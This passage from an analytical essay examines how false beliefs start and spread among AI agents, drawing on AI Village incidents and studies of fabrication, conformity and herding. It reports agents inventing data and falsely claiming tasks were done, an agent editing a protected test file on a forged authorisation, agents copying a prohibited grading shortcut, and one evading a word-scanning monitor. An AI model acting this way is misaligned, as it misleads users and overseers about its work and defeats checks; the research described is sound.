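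Newer models have also resisted a false belief. By the middle of 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro had become convinced that a "hostile, intelligent adversary" was at work in its computer, and had written a manifesto about it. AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, from July, describes how the organisers asked the other agents to help. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini might be wrong. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 advised it not to dismantle its firewall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it that the adversary was imaginary. After nine minutes Gemini agreed that everything worked. Its memory still contained the correction a week later, although it went back to blaming bugs for its misclicks.

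The contrast with 2025, when the Claude agents gave up tasks because of Gemini's bug reports, is encouraging, but the two cases are not directly comparable. The organisers had asked the agents to help Gemini, which hinted that the problem lay with Gemini, and an intelligent enemy inside the computer is much less plausible than a faulty button. In the loan affair a month later, the agents had no such hint, and the false story included a real theft. Newer models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were in the Village by then, but floomf2653's account gives them no part in the affair, so it is little evidence of how they behave.

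The number of incidents alone can't show whether the problem is shrinking. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day, and by 2026, according to Kozobarich, it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day. That is 27 times as many agent-hours a day, so incidents could rise even if each agent had become far more reliable.

None of these accounts shows how often this happens in deployed systems. Ratliff's 10 per cent is his own impression of how often his agents made things up, not of how often they believed each other. Eriksen counted the repositories that contained an invented name, but not the agents that read the instructions and declined to follow them.

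## How does an agent's guess turn into a recorded fact?

Most of the false beliefs described so far began when a single agent misread something or filled a gap with a plausible guess. The agent then stated the result as fact in a note or message, leaving out its doubt.

### Filling a gap

Sometimes an agent invents data as a placeholder and later treats it as real. When o3 had to open a Twitter account, starting with a fresh memory file, it got stuck and proposed an invented name and password as placeholders. When it had to create a personal website, it wrote about a made-up human called Alex Doe. AI Village suspected that as o3 shortened its notes, it kept such data but dropped the remark that they were invented. This would explain why o3 tended to treat its own inventions as real, but the organisers checked only how often that happened, not why. The unusual plausibility of o3's placeholders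 probably contributed, since a name such as "XXXX" would have remained recognisable as a placeholder however often the notes were rewritten.

An agent can also acquire a false belief without deciding to invent anything, when a command fails and the agent carries on as if it had worked. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes what happened when Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Google's command-line agent, asked it to move a folder's contents into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent didn't notice and started moving the files. The Windows move command renames a file if the destination doesn't exist, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. When Gupta couldn't find the subfolder, the agent tried to recover his files from it.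 The account is based on Gupta's own report and his log of the session, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to.

An agent is much less likely to report a false value when a failed tool call returns an error message. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. When the response had an error status, the model gave no dishonest answers under their main prompt. When the response had the status "ok" but no usable value, the share of dishonest answers ranged from 3.5 per cent, if the response broke off early, to 45.3 per cent, if "[REDACTED]" replaced the value. Overall, 14.1 per cent of 688 answers were dishonest. This figure includes answers that presented the unusable text as the real value,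 so outright inventions were less common.

Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to write, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. Dishonest answers fell to 0.87 per cent (six out of 688). The model could evidently tell in most cases that it had not retrieved a value, but without the extra sentence it did not always report this.

Agents also report actions that they intended to take but never completed. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up landing pages for its online shop, but a fan wrote to point out that it had done neither. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) documents a flight booking in which the agent clicked, waited, and announced success without taking the snapshot that would have shown it the page. Although the booking was not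 complete, the agent then created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the flight was booked. Another agent that checked the calendar would have seen both flights listed as confirmed.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false reports of success in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures (about one in 16 of all conversations) their closing message claimed that they had done what the customer wanted. The share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani identified the claims by their wording, a method that agreed with human readers in 91.5 per cent of a sample. In a second set of tasks, involving email, payments and shopping apps, agents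 sometimes recorded a success when they had read data but changed nothing.

### One false statement leads to others

A false statement stays in the model's context and influences what it writes next. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, before agents were common. They asked 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before giving a reason, and when the answer was wrong, they made up facts to support it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not a prime number because it equalled 13 × 745, which is in fact 9,685. When asked about such claims in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. Zhang and colleagues therefore think that the models made these claims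 to stay consistent with the first word of the answer, not out of ignorance.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made wrong answers much rarer. But in about 95 per cent of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained a false step that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

Many newer models write out their reasoning by default, so they are less likely to commit to an answer with their first word, but they can still reason towards a conclusion they have already reached. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest rate of false success in Advani's customer-service conversations, and its reasoning tended to justify the claim that the task was done instead of checking it. This may not be snowballing, however, because Advani did not ask the models about their claims in a separate session. The file hashes that o3 reported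 for the missing contact list also look like snowballing, but nobody has tested that either.

A new session helped the models in 2023 because it removed the wrong answer from the context, and they knew enough to judge the claim themselves. But an agent with a memory file starts its new session with notes that contain the claim, and it can't know from training what is in a particular folder.

### How notes lose their doubt

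In the Village, an agent can leave out its doubt about a guess when it writes a note at the end of a session, or later, when it shortens its memory file. The following invented example shows both.

1. The agent reasons, "We need guests. There may be a list from the spring survey. I think 93 people answered."
2. At the end of the session it writes, "Possible contact list from survey (93 people?). Look in Drive."
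3. It spends the next session on other work and writes, "Still to do: find contact list (93), probably in Drive."
4. The file exceeds its maximum length. The agent rewrites it, and the entry becomes, "List of 93 contacts, location to be confirmed."

Each version reasonably shortens the one before, and the last one even looks careful. But the uncertainty has shifted from whether the list exists to where it is, although the agent has learned nothing about the list.

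The most important change in this example comes at the third step, before any rewriting. This may be typical, since the Village's staff told the agents in May 2026 that they normally add to their notes rather than rewrite them. The agents may lose much of their doubt the first time they write something down, whereas Kozobarich emphasises what gets lost over many rounds of summarising.

Agents also sometimes cut their notes far more than they have to. On the day the Village devoted to memory, Claude Opus 4.5 cut its notes from about 7,000 words to 500, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about 18,000 to 823, according to AI Digest's model-written summary. The agents set up external files for the details, but they have to remember to open them in later sessions. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that it would believe its notes the next day and "act as though the compression is lossless".

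Recording a doubt in the notes is not always enough, because the agent may not act on it. Opus 4.1 had Heifer's rejection in its notes and still told charities that Heifer was using the tool. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rule in its notes to check the chat for its own earlier messages, but did not follow it and sent the same feedback twice. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". An agent may likewise disregard a note that a list is unconfirmed if nothing makes it look for the list before using it.

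### What the next agent receives

An agent that receives a claim usually sees one answer, without the alternatives the sender might as easily have given. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Anybody who saw all three would realise the model was guessing, but another agent would have received only one of them.

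Researchers use this kind of variation to estimate a model's uncertainty. One common measure, semantic entropy, takes several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the groups. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 bits if they all agree and about 2.3 bits if they are spread evenly over five different figures. Other estimators use the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or the confidence it reports when asked.

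*Lost in Communication*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested whether uncertainty estimates carry over when an orchestrator agent relays a subagent's reply. The researchers applied four standard estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tasks were of three kinds: recalling knowledge from training, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the researchers kept the relayed content fixed. They call this "vanishing uncertainty".

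A likely reason is that the estimators measure different things in the two agents. Suppose the subagent is asked ten times how many contacts there are and gives five different numbers, twice each, for an entropy of 2.3 bits. It sends one of these numbers, 93, to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator is then asked ten times what the subagent found, it will answer "93" every time, with an entropy of zero. The orchestrator is right to be certain about what the message contained, but that certainty is not evidence of how many contacts there are, so a monitor that looked only at the orchestrator would miss the subagent's uncertainty.

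The experiment covers a single handoff, so it doesn't show what happens over a longer chain or when agents keep notes. The weak correlation means that the orchestrator's uncertainty is a poor guide to the subagent's, but it doesn't prove that the orchestrator was more confident.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the format of a handoff makes the problem worse. A tool call has room for one choice, so an agent that barely preferred one option to another produces the same call as one that was sure. The result may then look more reliable than it is, because a filled-in field in a structured record suggests that somebody has checked it. The next agent can still estimate the risk for itself, but it can't recover the alternatives the first agent considered.

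In a small test with the model Qwen-1.5B, Shi and colleagues compared four things an agent might hand over: its answer alone, a confidence score, a description of its uncertainty in words, and data from the model's internal activations. The activations were the best guide to how uncertain the model had been. They are hard to use in a group like the Village, though, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders access to them, and one model could not readily interpret another's. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) proposes software that tracks which earlier outputs each agent used and estimates from this how likely each new output is to be wrong.

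Handing over the evidence may help more. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents sent an orchestrator a summary of their progress and uncertainty, a proposal for what to change, and the tool results that supported their report. Leaving out any of these lowered the success rate on GAIA2, a benchmark for agents, and leaving out the tool results lowered it most. The researchers ran each version only twice and measured completed tasks, not false beliefs. Still, o3 would have had trouble meeting a requirement to include tool results, because it had none to support its contact list.

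### Did the agent know it was guessing?

An agent that knows it is inventing something could label the invention at once, and the label might survive in its notes. Only a check can reveal an invention that the agent doesn't recognize as one. Tekofsky's review of 109,000 reasoning summaries is the best evidence from the Village on whether agents know they are inventing things. It found 64 cases in which agents stated an intent to fabricate. In those cases, the agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken.

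The count can miss many cases because the reviewers worked from summaries, which may omit a passing remark such as "I'll make up a link for now". A model's full reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek R1 hints and found that it mentioned a strong harmful hint 94.6 per cent of the time but reported fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. The helpful hints still affected the model, which rechecked its answers less often when it had one.

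The count also can't show what share of the agents' fabrications were deliberate, because Tekofsky gives the number of summaries but not the total number of fabrications. Placeholders make intent harder to judge as well. o3 deliberately made up an account name, but if its notes later presented the name as real, it could keep repeating the name without any sign of intent in its reasoning.

Other evidence is mixed. Halstead and Westover found that o3-mini's reasoning often revealed deliberate deception when they gave it certain tasks beyond its abilities, such as working through a program exactly as written. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training models to report separately on their own misbehaviour, with no penalty for admitting it. The models often confessed to things they had hidden in the main answer. When a confession failed, it was usually because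 the model was confused or unaware of its mistake. An agent that has forgotten that its data are placeholders would be in the same position.

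## Why do other agents believe it?

When one agent writes "The contact list is in Drive", another might believe it for several reasons. Trusting a colleague about something one hasn't seen is usually sensible. Companies also train models to be agreeable, so the second agent may avoid contradicting the first. It may treat the message as an instruction to use the list, because its real instructions reach it as text in the same context. And if several agents are already discussing the list, it may follow the majority. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different behaviour, so experiments can help distinguish between them.

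### Ordinary trust

An invented calculation shows how strong the case for trust can be. Suppose half of all projects have a contact list. If there is one, a certain colleague mentions it 40 per cent of the time. If there is none, the colleague makes one up 1 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds before the message by the ratio of these two rates:

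odds that the list exists = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.40 / 0.01) = 40 to 1

An agent that always believed this colleague would be wrong about once in 41 times, and checking every mention might waste more time than the occasional mistake. If the colleague made up a list in 20 per cent of the projects without one, the odds that a list it mentioned was real would be only 2 to 1. The Village agents had some reason to treat o3 as the less reliable kind of colleague, since it had already invented a budget and a phone, but they would have had to recognise those inventions and remember that they came from o3.

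If a third agent mentions the list after opening it, its message is new evidence. But if it has only read the first message, it would be just as likely to repeat the claim if the list didn't exist, so the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the odds stay at 40 to 1. A reader who treats the two messages as independent multiplies by 40 again and gets 1,600 to 1. Ordinary trust can therefore justify believing the first message, but not growing more confident as other agents repeat it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, makes the same point about agents persuading each other, which "adds confidence without adding evidence".

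Groups of agents often fail to make this correction. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents read the same feed of messages. Acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50 per cent whether the group took a majority vote or left the decision to a judge, even though the judge could read the original material. Agents may explain a conclusion in different ways while all relying on the same unverified connection.

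Copies of one model also tend to make the same guesses. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. Two copies might name the same non-existent file without having read each other's messages, so even then their agreement would be weak evidence that the file exists. This matters less for the four agents that looked for the contact list, because they ran on four different models.

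### Giving up a correct answer

Agents can accept a false claim even when they know the right answer, which ordinary trust doesn't fully explain. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent that knows the answer responds when other agents contradict it. They named the result after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory, originally that Nelson Mandela had died in prison in the 1980s.

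Xu and colleagues used 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 tasks, covering history, common misconceptions, general knowledge and specialised subjects. For each question, a language model picked the most plausible wrong answer, and the other agents then argued for it. The researchers put 13 models through five protocols:

- **Baseline.** The agent answers alone.
- **Generic group, short-term.** The agent reads messages from agents without special roles, all supporting the wrong answer, and replies at once.
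- **Role-based group, short-term.** The agent reads messages from five agents with different parts to play. One states the wrong answer, one adds invented details, one agrees, one speaks as an expert, and one expresses doubt before coming round.
- **Generic group, long-term.** After the generic discussion, the agent writes a summary of its answer and its thinking. It then answers the question again with only the summary to go on.
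- **Role-based group, long-term.** The agent does the same after the role-based discussion.

The main measure is the reality shift rate, the share of the questions an agent answers correctly alone that it gets wrong after hearing from the group. If R is the set of questions it answers correctly alone and W is the set it answers wrongly under a given protocol, the rate is σ = |W ∩ R| / |R|. An agent that gets 80 questions right alone, and then gets 20 of those 80 wrong after hearing from the group, has a rate of 25 per cent.

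The results for four of the models, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Wrong answers alone | Shift: generic, short-term | Shift: generic, long-term | Shift: roles, short-term | Shift: roles, long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.63 | 27.42 | 2.96 | 31.03 | 1.67 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.48 | 15.45 | 11.34 | 35.21 | 26.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.00 | 53.26 | 49.40 | 63.67 | 55.63 |
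| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.58 | 61.69 | 85.13 | 99.47 | 32.10 |

Every model abandoned some correct answers. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, abandoned almost all of them when faced with the role-based group. Even GPT-5 abandoned nearly a third of the answers it had just gotten right. Uncertainty about the facts can't explain shifts this large, so the messages must have influenced the agents in some other way.

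The other agents' roles mattered as well as their number. In the short-term protocols, nine of the 13 models gave up more correct answers to the role-based group than to the generic group, although both groups unanimously backed the same wrong answer. Claude 4 Sonnet gave up correct answers more than twice as often to the role-based group. In one of the paper's examples, an agent rejects the generic group's claim that humans have three tails but accepts it from the role-based group, which includes a supposed professional embryologist and a convinced sceptic.

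The tests of group size support the same conclusion. With generic groups, the reality shift rate of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from about 37 per cent with one persuader to about 56 per cent with seven, then levelled off. A single persuader therefore produced about two-thirds of the full effect without a majority.

With role-based groups, the rate peaked at over 63 per cent with six agents and then fell. When the group had nine or more agents, the listener made fewer mistakes overall than it did alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a large, well-coordinated group made the listener suspicious. That would explain the improvement, because an agent that notices the manipulation can rule out the answer the group is pushing. But the larger groups also had a different mix of roles, and those of nine or more ended with agents that only agreed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the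 effect of size.

### What the summaries changed

The long-term protocols resemble a memory file, since the agent's later answer depends on its own notes. For most models, the notes lowered the reality shift rate. In role-based groups, GPT-5's rate fell from 31.03 per cent to 1.67 per cent, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell only from 63.67 per cent to 55.63 per cent. In generic groups, Llama 3.1-8B was wrong more often after writing its summary.

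Xu and colleagues attribute the general improvement to memory decay, but an extra opportunity to reason may have helped more than any forgetting. In the short-term protocols, the model had to give only its answer, while in the long-term ones it could write out its thinking before answering again. In the tails example, the summary written after the generic discussion includes the agent's own knowledge of anatomy, which points to "none".

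The figure of 1.67 per cent also conflicts with another result in the paper. Working alone, GPT-5 got 17.63 per cent of the questions wrong, so losing 1.67 per cent of its correct answers could raise its total error rate to about 19 per cent at most, but the paper gives 39.33 per cent. Ten of the 13 models have error rates that are too high for their reality shift rates in this protocol, some only slightly, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The generic long-term results, where GPT-5's shift rate was 2.96 per cent, are better evidence that it recovers because they don't have this conflict.

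The study measures how well agents resist persuasion, which differs somewhat from the situation in the Village. The experimenters told the other agents which answer was wrong and instructed them to make it convincing. An agent that has made an honest mistake puts less effort into persuading others and may drop the claim when someone objects. The multiple-choice format also forced the listener to pick an answer when it might have preferred to say it was unsure.

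### Following the crowd

Other experiments remove the arguments. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, 168,480 agents running on 13 models took turns looking at the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

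Some agents had no information about the others. The rest saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and half of them also saw the songs ranked by that number. The agents could not message each other. All agents in a group ran on the same model, but their personas gave them different backgrounds and musical tastes.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the counts changed the outcome using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ p(i) log [p(i)/q(i)], where p(i) is song i's share of the recommendations in a group that sees the counts and q(i) is its share among agents that choose alone. D is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. On average, the agents' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when the list showed only the counts, and four times when the list was also ranked.

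Early chance events had lasting effects. For all 13 models, when the list was ranked, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents choosing alone did. The human groups moved back towards people's independent preferences over time in 15 of 16 cases, but the agent groups did not consistently do so.

Stronger models herded less. With the ranked list, GPT-5 diverged about as much as the human groups, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as much. Across the 13 models, the correlation between divergence and a general benchmark score was −0.85. The comparison with people is only approximate, because they listened to recordings and decided how many songs to try, whereas the agents read lyrics and always chose four.

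AI agents can conform without a persuasive colleague or an instruction to follow the majority. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a simple test in which agents choose between two meaningless options and receive no reward for agreeing. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia) studies this kind of choice across several models and group sizes. Following the majority is harmless when neither option is better, and it lets large groups coordinate. But *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models that did very well alone on a simple visual test began giving wrong answers under peer pressure.

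Agents herd less than people in some settings. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on investment decisions and found that AI agents followed each other less than human participants had. Such experiments usually give each participant a private hint about what an asset is worth, whereas the agents in the song study had only titles to go on when choosing what to read. Perhaps agents follow the crowd most when they have little information of their own, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

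De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, offer a model that would fit this pattern. In their model, the majority's position and an agent's own leaning both influence its choice, so an agent with no leaning has only the majority to go by. NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, studied agents choosing words in pairs and reports that a group can even settle on something its members did not initially favour. However, those agents were rewarded for picking the same word.

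A larger group doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a simplified mathematical model to show that if each agent attends to only a few of the messages it receives, the amount of independent information in the group stays limited no matter how many agents join.

### Agreeableness and authority

Agreeableness is easier to see when agents discuss a question. In a multi-agent debate, agents exchange reasons over several rounds and then vote, in the hope that they will catch each other's errors. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus*, using teams of ten copies of a small model that debated difficult questions for three rounds. The teams often did worse than a model working alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this partly to sycophancy, which led agents to abandon their own answers for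 those of other agents.

But agents don't agree equally with everyone. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, communication made the groups more accurate, and agents with the correct answer had the strongest influence on the others. If the agents had simply agreed with whoever was speaking, correct answers would have had no advantage. Mathematics may be a favourable case, because an agent can check a mathematical argument by following the steps but can't check a message about a contact list by reasoning alone.

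Some agents give a group's answer even when their own reasoning leads to a different one. *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One* (alphasignalai) describes an experiment by Shehata and Li in which a model had to check a chain of facts while its prompt said that named auditor models had agreed on a result, which was wrong. Models could work out the right answer and still give the auditors' answer. No other agents took part, so the experiment shows only how a model responds to a reported consensus. Shehata and Li also tested groups of agents in 12,804 runs on three benchmarks. *The Inverse-Wisdom Law* (Shehata and Li, 2026) concludes that such groups put agreement among themselves above the truth.

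An agent that doubts a list exists but writes as though it does misleads the next agent as much as a convinced one would, because the next agent can't see the doubt. Agreeableness is therefore a plausible reason for a false claim to spread through a group. It explains the Village case less well, because the agents there spent hours on searches that politeness alone did not require.

Authority may have played a larger part there, since the search began with an instruction from o3, the self-appointed "ops lead". An instruction to look up a list implies that the list exists, and an agent that sets out to follow it accepts this without considering whether it is true.

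In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) compared the effects of authority and example in a software task. The agents had to repair a program without editing a protected test file, although they could not pass the test without editing it. GPT-5.6 Sol never edited the file after reading that another agent had done so. When a forged message said that somebody had authorised the edit, and the agent had a full set of editing tools, it edited the file in two of seven runs. Claude Fable 5.1 never did. The numbers are small, and the task concerned permission to act, not belief in a fact, but the results suggest that a message can have more influence when it seems to come from someone in charge.

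A colleague's example can also strongly influence other agents once it appears to have official approval. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes coding experiments in which agents frequently copied a prohibited shortcut after seeing that the grading system had accepted it from a colleague.

### Relying on other agents for the facts

Two of Anthropic's experiments more closely resemble the problem of an unseen file, because the agents had to get facts from each other that they could not have learned in training. In one, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a simulated world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts told it about different but overlapping parts of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

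Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts said. Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, while the other excluded the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. When the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, but Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally did better.

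The listener was right to trust all the scouts at first, because it had no reason to suspect any of them, but it should not have kept trusting the liar after the contradictions appeared. Ordinary trust explains the initial decision much better than the later one. The Sonnet models' results therefore suggest that they failed to track which agents had been reliable, and this would also have been a weakness in dealing with o3.

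The listener could compare the liar's statements with those of honest scouts reporting on the same roads. The Village agents had no such check when the mailing list first came up. Nobody else had any information about the list, so an agent that compared its colleagues' messages would have found only that they repeated the claim or didn't mention it.

The other experiment tested whether agents would share facts that the rest of the group didn't know. Groups of four agents discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring somebody or buying a property, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also knew facts that should have led the group to choose the better one.

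Groups running on Mythos 5 gave a majority of their votes to the better option in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. For the other models, the figure ranged from 17 to 36 per cent. Four agents voting at random would produce such a majority 31 per cent of the time, so none of the other models did much better than chance, and the weakest did considerably worse. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the groups failed to combine information that each model could easily interpret.

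Human groups show the same pattern, according to Anthropic. People either don't mention what only they know, or don't insist on it once the others seem to agree. An agent that has opened a folder and found it empty might do the same if the other agents are already discussing the list they expect to find there. Its observation would settle the question, but the agent would have to report it and persuade the others to give it more weight than several confident messages.

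General distrust would protect a listener from a lying scout, but it would also make it harder for the one agent with the decisive fact to convince the rest. Anthropic concludes that all the models it tested have abstract knowledge that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but don't reliably apply it unless prompted.

### From quiz questions to files and tasks

The percentages from the Mandela study don't show how many agents would believe in a file that doesn't exist. The reality shift rate counts only questions that an agent can answer correctly on its own, and an agent that hasn't looked in a shared drive has no correct belief about its contents for the group to change.

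Knowing a subject well appears to give an agent some protection against a false claim, perhaps because it has something to check the claim against, but this protection is unreliable. In short-term role-based groups, the average reality shift rate was 39.63 per cent for general knowledge, which the models knew best, and 67.46 per cent for specialised subjects. But the rate was lower for history than for specialised subjects, although the models made far more mistakes about history when they answered alone. In generic groups, the models gave up more correct answers about general knowledge than about common misconceptions.

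GPT-5's recovery is the encouraging result least likely to carry over. When it wrote its summary, it could use what it had learned in training to correct what the group had told it. An agent summarising a discussion about a contact list has no such knowledge. It can only record what the others said and, at best, that nobody has opened the list yet. A strong model may therefore lose much of the advantage it has over a weak one in a quiz, though not necessarily all of it, since Mythos 5 did well with the scouts by comparing reports about a world it couldn't see.

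In other respects, the quizzes may make agents look more gullible than they are at work. The listeners in the Mandela study faced deliberate persuasion and could not look anything up, whereas an agent with tools can open the folder and check. Zhang also ran teams of three agents that shared a code repository and a message board, using GPT-5.6 Sol alone or with Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These agents typically verified a teammate's claim themselves before acting on it.

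That is better evidence about current models than a quiz taken by GPT-5 or Claude 4 Sonnet, and it suggests that agents don't have to believe each other when checking is easy. The agents in Zhang's teams could settle most disputes by opening a file or running a test in their shared repository. A contact list that might be anywhere in an online drive, under any name, is harder to check for, because an agent that finds nothing in one folder can always suppose the list is in another.

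## Why does the belief survive failed searches and human correction?

The Village agents kept searching for their contact list after they had failed to find it and a person who knew the facts had told them it didn't exist. The failed searches should have made them doubt the list was real, and the correction should have ended the search. One likely reason they continued is that searching left files and messages that looked like evidence of the list. Agents may also have counted repetitions of one claim as separate reports, and they could often explain away what people told them.

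### How a search produces its own evidence

In a false-evidence cascade, agents' reactions to a false claim leave traces that they and others then count as evidence for it. The process is a loop:

1. An agent claims that something exists, such as a contact list.
2. Other agents act on the claim by searching for the list or making a file to hold it.
3. Their actions leave traces, such as files, chat messages and notes.
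4. An agent comes across these traces, takes them as signs that the list exists, and acts on them in turn.

The search for the 93-person list left at least four kinds of trace: Sonnet's empty "export" file, o3's hashes, the "rebuilt" lists, and the chat messages and agents' notes recording hours of searching. Each could suggest that a real list existed or had existed.

One way to judge a trace is to ask whether it would look different if the claim were false. Sonnet was following an instruction, so it would have made the same empty file either way. Agents that believe in a list will search for it whether or not it exists, so a log of their search is not evidence that it does. A reply from somebody who remembered joining the list would have been evidence, but the agents had no such reply.

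It is unclear which of these traces the agents relied on. The loan affair is a clearer example of the loop, because GLM-5.2 numbered its suspicions. By the time Opus 4.5 failed to recognise its own message, the list of supposed manipulation attempts had reached the sixties. A long list makes another attempt seem likely, even if many of the earlier entries were mistakes.

### Counting one report four times

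Repetition can protect a belief from failed searches when agents count repeated reports as independent evidence. Suppose the odds that a list exists are even, and agents are four times as likely to report a list when there is one as when there isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4. If four agents each report the list after looking for themselves, the odds become 256 to 1. If three of them are only repeating the first, their messages add no evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1.

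Suppose the agents search twice, and each search has an 80 per cent chance of finding the list if it exists. A search fails 20 per cent of the time if the list exists and every time if it doesn't, so each failure multiplies the odds that the list exists by 0.2, and two failures multiply them by 0.04.

| | All four reports counted as independent | Repetitions ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
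| After four reports | 256 to 1 (99.6%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| After one failed search | 51 to 1 (98%) | 0.8 to 1 (44%) |
| After two failed searches | 10 to 1 (91%) | 0.16 to 1 (14%) |

The group that miscounts gives each failed search the right weight, but it started out far too confident that the list exists. It would need four failed searches before it thought the list more likely not to exist, while the group that counts correctly needs only one.

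The cascade makes this worse if every failed search also leaves a trace, such as a new file, that the agents count as another independent report. The failure multiplies the odds that the list exists by 0.2 and the trace multiplies them by 4, so each search lowers the odds by only a fifth. After two failed searches, the group is still more than 99 per cent confident that the list exists, and the odds fall below even only after 25. If each trace multiplied the odds by more than 5, every failed search would make the agents more confident.

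Nobody has measured how much weight agents give to repeated messages or to traces of their own work, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

### What a failed search rules out

The figure of 80 per cent is also generous, because a failed search is evidence against a claim only if the search could have found the thing. In the sabotage game of March 2026, described in AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!*, the agents scanned new code for more than 45 forbidden egg-related words. Claude Opus 4.6 got past the scanner by using numbers to draw an egg shape in the code that controls the game's appearance. The egg stayed in the game all day while the other agents repeatedly declared a perfect defence. Their scans were almost worthless as evidence because a word search could not have detected the shape.

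An agent that searches the same folder again with the same terms will miss the same things, so its second failure adds little evidence. Counting that failure in full lowers the group's belief too far, just as counting a repeated report raises it too far. If the second search in the example repeated the first, the careful group should stay at 44 per cent instead of falling to 14.

Searches also can't distinguish a list that never existed from one that somebody deleted. Suppose the agents initially thought there was a 45 per cent chance that the list was still in the drive, a 5 per cent chance that somebody had deleted it, and a 50 per cent chance that it had never existed. After the four miscounted reports and two failed searches, deletion becomes the most likely explanation, at about 71 per cent, and the chance that the list never existed falls below 3 per cent. Further searching can't help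 much, because even if the agents became certain that the drive held no list, they would still be about 96 per cent sure that there had once been one.

This may be why the Village agents tried to "recover" and "rebuild" their list, and why they came to believe their form had lost responses. To rule out that the list had been deleted, they would have needed evidence about the past, such as a history of changes to the folder or an account from someone who knew what had happened.

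### Information cascades in economics

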